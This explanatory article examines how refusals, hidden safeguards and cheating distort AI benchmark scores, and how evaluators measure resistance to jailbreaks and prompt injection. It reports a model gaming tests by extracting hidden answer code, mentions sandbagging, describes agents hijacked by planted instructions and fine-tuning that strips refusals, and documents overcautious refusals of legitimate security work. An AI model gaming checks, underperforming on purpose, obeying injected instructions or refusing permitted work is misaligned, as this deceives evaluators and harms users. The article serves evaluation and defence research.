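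Mercor did not say how many tasks the classifier diverted, but its other results allow a rough estimate of how many would explain the fall. Mercor's *Best AI models for coding & software engineering work* reports that Opus 4.8 scores 43.3% on observability. If the diverted tasks were typical, diverting one would lower its chance of success by about 26 percentage points. The classifier would then have to divert about 73% of the tasks to cause the whole 19-point fall.

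A smaller share would be enough if changing models partway through a task hurts performance, or if the classifier mostly diverted tasks that Fable 5 could do and Opus 4.8 couldn't. The share must be at least 19%, because each diverted task can remove at most one success. So the classifier is a sufficient explanation if Mercor's logs show diversions on 70% of the tasks, but if they show diversions on only 10%, something else must have changed too, or chance played a part.

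In July, Fable 5 kept first place on the full APEX-SWE benchmark with 54.8%, against 45.3% for Opus 4.8, but it had scored 65.5% in June. A competing model that scored 60% in both months would have ranked behind Fable 5 in June and ahead of it in July, without either company training a better model.

### Safeguards that outsiders can't see

Mercor could in principle count the diverted tasks, because a visible fallback leaves a record. Fable 5's first safeguard on AI development left no record that users could find. The original system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), listed methods such as changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and applying a small amount of extra training.

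Suppose an outsider gives such a model 100 tasks about training language models, and it solves 60. Perhaps 60% is simply its level of skill. Or perhaps it normally solves 80%, but the safeguard affected half the tasks and cut its success on those to 40%. In general, if the safeguard affects a share *d* of the tasks and lowers the success rate on them from *p* to *p*′, the outsider sees

(1 − *d*)*p* + *dp*′,

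which is one number that depends on three unknowns. Running more tasks makes the 60% more precise but doesn't separate the two explanations.

Reading the failed answers may not help either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of this safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which an evaluator would also expect from a weak model. A much lower score on tasks that involve training language models than on other programming of similar difficulty could come from the safeguard or from a real gap in the model's skill. Anthropic could find out which by checking its records or running the model without the safeguard, but an outsider could do neither.

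Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so it would probably have made no visible difference to a general benchmark, but it could have affected most tasks in a benchmark of AI research skills. Forecasters and governments use such benchmarks to judge whether a model could speed up AI development, and a hidden safeguard would lead them to underestimate the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported complaints that the safeguard would hinder benchmarking.

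*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that a visible refusal lets an attacker know that an attempt has failed, which helps them improve the next one, while a quiet drop in quality reveals much less. The same post argues that hiding the safeguard also stops honest users from reporting mistakes, because they can't tell when it has wrongly affected them. Evaluators likewise can't tell when the safeguard has affected the answers they are scoring.

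Anthropic dropped the hidden version within days, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The fallback that replaced it is visible, so evaluators can count these cases like any others. Visibility matters because users may not notice the difference. One commenter on the post said they were switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and that the work was good enough that they would not have noticed without being told.

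In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. That trust matters to evaluators because they learned of the first hidden safeguard from Anthropic's system card and have no reliable test for one that a developer doesn't disclose.

Ordinary refusals can also be hard to see. In RefusalBench, 15.8% of all answers attempted the task but left out substantial parts of it, with explicit caveats. A grader that marks answers only right or wrong could fail many of these, and a simple count of refusals would leave them out.

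### When a model cheats

Cheating leaves the same kind of gap in the results as a refusal does. If a model finds the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have done the task honestly.

The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. METR defined cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use a strategy that the task didn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

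METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model did the task as set. This method understates the model's skill if the model cheated on tasks it could have done honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model didn't do.

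Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A strong model passes most of the short tasks, so the task length at which its success rate drops to 50% depends heavily on the long ones. Without the missing data, the upper end of the interval for that length is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It also thought the prompts and exact wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats, so a comparison of two time horizons may partly reflect how the evaluator phrased the rules.

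### Choosing the question before the test

Drug trials face a similar problem when patients stop taking the drug, or take another one because the first isn't working. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for drug regulators and companies, addressed this in its 2019 guideline ICH E9(R1). ICH E9(R1) says investigators should state in advance exactly what quantity the trial is meant to estimate, called the *estimand*, including how they will treat each kind of interruption.

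The guideline describes five strategies, and each has a counterpart for refusals:

| Strategy | In a drug trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's final result, whatever happened along the way | Mark the final answer, even if a fallback model wrote it |
| Composite | Treat stopping the drug as a bad outcome | Treat a refusal as a failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if the patient had not stopped | Estimate the result if the classifier had not stepped in |
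| While on treatment | Use the results up to the point where the patient stopped | Give credit for the work done before the refusal |
| Principal stratum | Compare the drugs in patients who would have stayed on either one | Compare the models on tasks that neither would refuse |

This is only an analogy, because the guideline was designed for medicines, and LatchBio, Mercor and METR do not refer to it in their posts on these models. But it helps show the problem with leaving out the tasks that each model refused. Doing so scores the two models on different sets of tasks, and none of the guideline's five strategies compares two drugs in different groups of patients.

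An evaluator can give every task to both models and see which tasks both attempt. In most drug trials, each patient gets only one of the drugs, so researchers can't directly observe which patients would have stayed on whichever drug they were given.

Stating the estimand in advance would also stop evaluators from choosing a rule after seeing the results. In the worked example, an evaluator could use the same run to report either a 14-point win for Model A, by dropping its refusals, or an 18-point win for Model B, depending on which model they preferred.

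### Ways to make the comparison fairer

The simplest fix is to compare models only on the tasks that both attempted, as Tessl did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. In the worked example, Model A attempted 60 tasks and solved 48 (80%). Model B would solve about 50 of the same 60 (83%), so the better model now ranks first. The gap is about three points instead of six because the comparison leaves out most of the hard tasks, where Model B has its biggest lead.

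Comparing models only on prompts they all answered works best for two models at a time. Each extra model can remove more tasks, and a leaderboard restricted to prompts that all 19 models in RefusalBench answered would have very few left, since Kimi K2.6 alone refused 94.6% of the time. The result also applies only to the subjects covered by the remaining tasks. For example, a comparison of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on mouse biology could be fair without showing how they compare on virology.

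A statistical model can try to correct for refused tasks. The simplest method, used in the worked example, is to calculate a success rate for each kind of task and weight it by that kind's share of the whole test. More elaborate methods estimate the difficulty of each task from the results of many models. All of these methods need enough attempted tasks of each kind. Model A attempted only ten hard tasks, so its 30% success rate on them has a standard error of about 14 points, which adds about 7 points of uncertainty to its overall score. If a model refuses every task of some kind, as Fable 5.1 did with LatchBio's long tasks, there is no success rate to weight, and the analyst has to use evidence from other models or from tests without classifiers. If the answers are missing not at random, the estimate can be wrong no matter how many tasks there are.

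Bounds avoid these assumptions, but they often can't rank the models. Model A's capability lies between 48% and 88%, depending on how many of the 40 blocked tasks it could have solved, and Model B's 66% falls inside that range. It is more useful to calculate how many of the blocked tasks Model A would have to solve to match Model B, which statisticians call a *tipping-point analysis*. Model A would need 18 of the 40, or 45%. It solved only 30% of the hard tasks it attempted, so Model B is probably ahead. A reader who disagrees would have to believe that Model A could solve at least 45% of the blocked tasks. This analysis takes one line to report and would improve most tables that compare a heavily safeguarded model with another.

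Reporting refusal rates by subject would help readers even if evaluators did nothing else. A laboratory that studies mice and one that studies viruses could each estimate how much of its own work a model would decline, which an overall rate doesn't show. Developers already publish some of this information. In a later post on Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic wrote that users should see far fewer fallbacks on everyday health and educational questions, but that requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to Opus 5. Evaluators can use this to identify which comparisons to distrust, but not to measure how far off they are.

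Published refusal rates should include a date, because classifiers change, and a description of the setup. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of their prompts, the refusal rates of the two Claude models they tested changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the three models from other companies changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. For models like those three, a refusal rate measured under one system prompt may be a poor predictor of how often the model will refuse under a customer's system prompt.

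## Measuring capability with the safeguards off

Weighted averages and tipping-point analyses can only estimate how a model would have done on the tasks it refused. A developer can measure this directly by switching the safeguards off and running those tasks. Anyone judging whether a model could help someone cause serious harm needs the result, because a model that refuses in a test may still comply for another user or at a later time. Buyers seldom need it, because they will use the system with its safeguards on.

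Safeguards can fail under attack. Anthropic judged that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible, and a jailbreak led to the model's withdrawal in June 2026. Developers also loosen safeguards, for example by retuning a classifier that blocks too much harmless work. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, could run the model without any classifiers. Anyone can download and modify an *open-weight* model, because its developer publishes the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues noted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many such models.

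### Refusals that look like inability

*SecRespond* (2026) is a benchmark of how well AI agents investigate a computer system after a break-in. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time it was given one of the ten simulated incidents, which involved a worm (a program that spreads by itself), and produced no report. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 81.5 and 60.9 on the two measures for that incident. On the other nine, Opus 4.7 averaged higher than Opus 4.6 on both measures, so it is unlikely to have lost the skill to handle the tenth.

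Refusals also prevented the nonprofit SaferAI from completing most of a comparison between Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on it, while GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. A score that counted refusals as failures would probably have ranked GLM-5.2 well above Opus 4.7, yet SaferAI considered GLM-5.2 a few months behind. SaferAI must have based that judgement partly on other evidence, since the unfinished benchmark can't support it.

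Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, recorded separately whether each of ten models complied with a security request and whether its work was correct. Five of the seven closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's service, refused every risky request, so their results on those requests don't show how skilled they are. The three open-weight models rarely refused and succeeded on 59–64% of the risky requests. An attacker with ordinary access would get more help from the open-weight models, but they aren't necessarily the most skilled.

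Refusing the last step of an attack may not prevent much harm either. Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models working demonstrations of software flaws and asked them to build full attacks. Where the demonstration already gave strong control over the target, one model succeeded on 18 of 24 tasks, compared with 11 of 24 without the demonstration. So a model that supplies the demonstration but refuses to write the attack could still do much of the development for someone who finishes the attack elsewhere.

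A closed model's score with its safeguards off is also a rough forecast of what open-weight models will be able to do a few months later, if the current lag between them holds. The score with safeguards on can't be used this way, because refusals don't carry over to someone else's model. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI found the same on its narrow cyber tasks, and argued that defenders should use their access to the best closed systems before similar capabilities appear without the same safeguards.

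### Ways to take refusals out

A developer can test a helpful-only model. OpenAI did this with o3, a closed model, and treated the result as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

A developer can also switch off the classifiers around the ordinary model, as OpenAI did for UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This leaves the model's refusal training in place, so the evaluator still has to count refusals and decide how to score them.

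Under *trusted access*, a developer gives selected outsiders a less restricted version of a model, usually for defensive work. Ordinary safeguards can block such work. Saebo and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, leading models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, and Hugging Face switched to self-hosted open-weight models. An evaluator with trusted access can measure skills that safeguards hide in the public version, but only in the subjects where the developer has lifted them.

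Anyone with a model's weights can change its behaviour by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on chosen material. Fine-tuning can reduce refusals, add skill, or do both.

Evaluators without any of this access can ask harmless questions that require similar knowledge. For instance, a question about a mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol tests some of the skill a weapons project would need. A model may not refuse such questions, but the evaluator has to argue that success on them predicts success on the dangerous task.

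### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. Other developers had estimated the possible harms of their open-weight releases by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that this tested only the released version, although a determined attacker would modify it. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and tested the modified model.

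The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. They first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with a computer terminal.

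The biology results show that refusals can make a score badly misleading. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused. Human experts score about 20%, and the modified model scored higher than they did. The other three biology tests use harmless questions, which the released model seldom refused, so its ordinary scores on them were informative. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

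In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused, and further training raised scores on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

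The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, did worse on the others, and did no better in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

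The study also tested whether gpt-oss would add to the danger from existing open-weight models. It compared the modified gpt-oss with those models without giving them the same training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous and so erred on the side of caution. Its estimate of the maximum risk, however, is more likely to be too low, because the training data were limited, the tools were simple, and OpenAI did not restore the hazardous biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, although the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio collaborated on additional biology tests and likewise found the modified model roughly level with o3.

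The reassuring result for cybersecurity no longer holds for open-weight models in general. In 2026, the security company Irregular tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases, each adding a little risk, could eventually bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

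### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 makes the effect of safeguards unusually easy to see, because the two models have the same weights. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, who defend important software. Anthropic used Mythos 5 to measure the model's underlying capability and Fable 5 to measure what ordinary users would get.

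| Question | Version the finding describes | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Can it help make chemical or biological weapons? | Mythos 5 | Treated as able to help with known weapons, but judged below the threshold for novel ones |
| How good is it at cyber tasks? | Both | Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as building attacks; Fable 5 is similar to Opus 4.8 |
| How hard are the cyber safeguards to break? | Fable 5 | Extremely hard, but not impossible |
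| Can planted instructions hijack it? | Mythos 5, extended to Fable 5 | Broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model |
| How does it do on general benchmarks? | Both | Similar scores, except where Fable 5's classifiers step in |

Fable 5's classifiers routed cyber tasks to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had published only Fable 5's cyber results, readers could have concluded that the new model was no better at hacking than Opus 4.8. The large gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is the effect of the safeguards, and readers can see it only because Anthropic reported both versions.

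The biology finding shows why the choice matters for a release decision. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Testing only Fable 5 would have produced mostly blocked requests and little evidence that the judgement was close.

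Other developers also have an interest in the unrestricted version. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding and confirming software flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The Straits Times described a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Fable 5 would have been the wrong model for either comparison because its classifiers would have blocked much of the work.

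Anthropic's choice of which version to test is less convincing for prompt injection, where it applied the Mythos 5 results to Fable 5. This is reasonable for most tasks because the two share weights. But when Fable 5's fallback is on, Opus 4.8 may take over partway through a task, and the agent's resistance to planted instructions then also depends on Opus 4.8.

Removing safeguards also doesn't guarantee that a model will try its best. It might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic checked for this separately, partly through an automated audit of a helpful-only version.

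### What company policies and laws require

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared twelve AI companies' published policies on severe risks. Seven of the policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called for full elicitation in evaluations. The policies of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

Full elicitation matters because most of these policies base the safeguards a model needs on its capability. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the next level, Critical, also needs them during development. If refusals counted as inability, a model with strong safeguards would score low and appear not to need them. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by defining its thresholds as the levels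 at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures".

Microsoft's policy, as quoted in METR's survey, rates a model Low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it either doesn't respond to questions about such attacks or responds with information that is already public. Read literally, this gives a highly capable model a Low rating if it refuses every question. Microsoft is also one of the seven companies that commit to full elicitation, so its evaluators presumably try to get past refusals before they apply the definition, but the definition would be safer if it explicitly required this.

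Regulators also start from capability. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers of systemic risk in terms of what a model can do. They may also include its *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do, so they could take refusals into account but could not define the tiers by refusal rates alone. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

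METR's survey covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, published after the rewrite, Anthropic still based its findings about chemical and biological weapons on the model without its safeguards.

### The case for publishing both results

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, written for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued that companies should publish results from both before and after mitigation (adding safeguards). A government can use the earlier results to judge how much harm to prepare for if the safeguards fail, while the later results show whether the safeguards work.

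A single score for a finished product doesn't separate the model's capability from the strength of its safeguards. Suppose an attacker gets past the safeguards with probability *s*, and the model can do a share *C* of the harmful tasks. If the two are independent, the attacker succeeds on a share *sC* of the tasks. That share is 4% for a model with weak safeguards and low capability (*s* = 80%, *C* = 5%), and also for one with strong safeguards and high capability (*s* = 5%, *C* = 80%). A company that tested only the finished products would report the same score for both, but if someone removed the safeguards completely, the attacker would succeed on 5% of the tasks with the first model and 80% with the second.

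Bowen and colleagues tried their approach on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used WMDP-Chem, a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct on the mild questions | Complied with the dangerous requests |
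|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

A knowledge test alone would not have separated o1 from GPT-4o, and a compliance test alone would not have shown that o1 scored much higher on knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bowen and colleagues set illustrative limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o exceeded both, which they called a serious safety concern. They judged o1 suitable for release through a controlled service as long as OpenAI kept its weights secure, and thought the other two models might be safe even with broader access.

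They said that the limits were arbitrary and that this was not a formal safety evaluation. The conclusions depend on the limits. With a knowledge limit of 50%, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would move into the same group as o1. WMDP is also mainly a multiple-choice test, so a good score may not mean that a model could guide someone through a real project. The mild questions may also no longer get past the filters. Fable 5 refused more than a third of GPQA Diamond, an ordinary science test. This suggests that outsiders testing such models now need access to a version without safeguards.

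The case study provides little evidence about those four models, but the argument for publishing both results doesn't depend on it. Few companies published both in 2025. Bowen and colleagues credited OpenAI with doing so for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude without clearly defining the term, Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1. Bowen and colleagues asked companies to disclose, at a minimum, whether a model exceeds danger thresholds set in advance. This would tell the public less than full scores, but it would also give less help to people looking for the most dangerous model.

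### What testing without safeguards costs

A score from a model without safeguards describes a system that most people can't use. A security analyst who chose Fable 5 because of Mythos 5's cyber results would get roughly the performance of Opus 4.8. Labelling the score with the exact version prevents this mistake only if other people keep the label when they copy the number into their own tables.

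The test version may also differ from the public one in more than its refusals. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss, and noted that their numbers were not exactly comparable with those for the release. Their training also added skill, so the rise in the biology scores reflects more than the loss of refusals. This is fine for a claim about the worst case, since a real attacker could add skill too, but an evaluator making a claim about the released model's skill would want to report scores for the model with only its refusals removed.

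Sometimes a version of the model without safeguards isn't worth the effort. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the ordinary o3 because o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. Even if o3 could have solved every task it refused, its score would have risen by less than a percentage point.

Access is a harder problem. UK AISI could test GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers only because OpenAI cooperated, while SaferAI had to abandon its benchmark on Opus 4.7, and FAR.AI's researchers had to rely on mild chemistry questions. A developer that controls access can decide who tests its model and for how long, which makes it harder for outsiders to check an unwelcome result. Bowen and colleagues recommended that government AI security institutes get access to models without safeguards, under strict security. That would help the institutes, but academics and nonprofits would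 still depend on what the institutes and developers chose to publish. Giving many more testers access would increase the risk of an unrestricted model leaking.

If the safeguards hold, a score measured without them overstates what attackers can currently do, and a developer that reacts to it may block too much. The five closed models that refused all of the risky requests in *CyberDualEval* also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Such refusals turn away some defenders, as Hugging Face found.

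The usual reply is that underestimating danger is a worse mistake than overestimating it. Let *q* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the harm from releasing a dangerous model without restrictions, and *K* the loss from restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model is the better choice when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*K*, or equivalently when *q* is greater than *K*/(*K* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *K*, a developer should restrict the model once the probability that it is dangerous passes 1%. A test that counts refusals as inability can push the estimate of *q* below that threshold when the true probability is well above it.

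The reply is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It is weaker for a closed model, whose developer can tighten a classifier or withdraw the product after a mistake, though perhaps not before someone has done harm. The reply also doesn't make *K* zero. A developer that has found a dangerous skill still has to decide how much legitimate work to block, so it needs to know how often its safeguards stop attackers and how often they block legitimate users.

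## Measuring resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection

An evaluator has to attack a system to find out how often its safeguards stop attackers, and the result depends on how strong the attacker is. The evaluator therefore has to specify what counts as a successful attack, what the attacker knows, how much they can spend and how many times they can try. Readers can't compare attack success rates without these details.

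### The attacker's goal and knowledge

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. Participants planted instructions in the emails, code and web pages that the agents read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

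The second condition changes the results substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions on its reply in about 53% of those, giving a published attack success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%. It met the conditions on its reply in about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 on the published measure, but about eight times as vulnerable if only the harmful action counts. A bank that worries about stolen money, whether or not the customer notices, should use the second comparison.

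The competition gave attackers more knowledge than most would have in practice. They saw the whole conversation up to the attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound, but only for attacks that must work within a single turn. An attacker who could see the agent's response and follow up might do better.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, measured how much it helps an attacker to know what the user asked for. The attack diverted GPT-4o from its task in 22.6% of tests when the attacker knew the user's request and in 7.1% when the attacker didn't. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the rates were 50% and 32%.

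### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, 100 attempts would give a 39% chance, and at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, success would be almost certain. A low rate per attempt therefore protects a system only if something limits the number of attempts, such as a cost for each one or a good chance of getting caught.

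The formula also shows that a system can resist every attack in a test and still be vulnerable. If an evaluator tries 100 independent attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and the competition shows how far off the formula can be. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 325 per scenario if spread evenly. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but participants succeeded in 13.

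This is probably partly because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune to attack and each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, not the 63% expected if every task had a 1% rate, because repeated attempts never succeed on the immune half. Participants also chose which scenarios to spend time on, so the number of attempts varied.

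However, attackers can reuse an attack once they find one that works. In the competition, a group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who has found something like this has a much better chance on the next attempt than the average rate suggests. But the same text doesn't always work twice. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

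Evaluators also have to decide whether to calculate the success rate from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. In Dziemian and colleagues' study, participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times, so the overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. The study used the rate per attempt, which is better for estimating how much work an attacker has to do.

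An evaluator can get a far higher attack success rate by starting with attacks that have already worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition, held in March and April 2025, with 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. It also reports how 19 models fared against 4,700 of the best attacks. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten, the figure approached 100% for most models. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, which is realistic if attackers share what works.

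Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than results on fixed test sets suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that get past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Yu and colleagues stress in their review of safety benchmarks that even a good estimate of the attack success rate isn't the probability that a customer will suffer an attack, which also depends on how often attacks occur. If an assistant read 1,000 outside documents a day and one in 10,000 contained an attack, it would encounter about 37 attacks a year. At a success rate of 8.5%, about three would succeed each year, and at 0.5%, about one every five or six years. If one document in 100 contained an attack, about 18 would succeed each year even at the 0.5% rate. Yu and colleagues recommend calling benchmark results observed frequencies, not probabilities, and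 combining them with estimates of how common attacks are in real use.

### AgentDojo's three measures

An agent that ignores every email can't fall for instructions in an email, but it also can't do much work. A robustness test therefore has to measure whether the agent still does its job. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark that does this with 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing a calendar or paying a bill. They combined these with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. They report three measures:

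- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any side effects that the attacker wanted.
- The *targeted attack success rate* is the share of security cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Programs check the state of the simulated inbox or bank account afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided AI judges because an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

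| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

These are 2024 models, so the numbers are now mainly useful for showing how the measures work. An ordinary capability benchmark would report only the first column, where GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are nearly level. They are also close in the second column and differ widely only in the third, where the attacker succeeded about four times as often against GPT-4o.

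Command R+ has by far the lowest attack success rate, and its task performance barely drops under attack. But it completes only a quarter of its tasks even without an attack, so its apparent security is a weak reason to choose it.

By the definition of utility under attack, an agent that finishes its user's task but also carries out the attacker's instruction has failed. The published figures probably don't follow this definition strictly, and count some cases as successes for both the user and the attacker. Under the strict definition, GPT-4o would have finished the user's task in 50.1% of all cases, when the attack failed in only 52.3%. That is a 96% success rate in the cases where the attack failed, compared with 69% when there was no attack. Evaluators could remove the doubt by publishing how many cases ended with the user's task done, the attacker's task done, both or neither.

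Defences can also lower utility. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a program that stops the agent when it detects a planted instruction, and found that its false alarms significantly reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o completed. Another defence made the agent choose its tools before it read outside material. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but in 17% of the test cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

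### Agents too weak to finish the attacker's task

A low attack success rate may mean that an agent resists attacks, or that it gives in but fails to complete the attacker's task. Evtimov and colleagues separated the two in WASP. An AI judge decided whether the attack had diverted the agent from its user's task, and a program checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. They ran 84 tests on each setup.

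| Agent | Diverted by the attack | Achieved the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86% | 17% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 4% | 61% |
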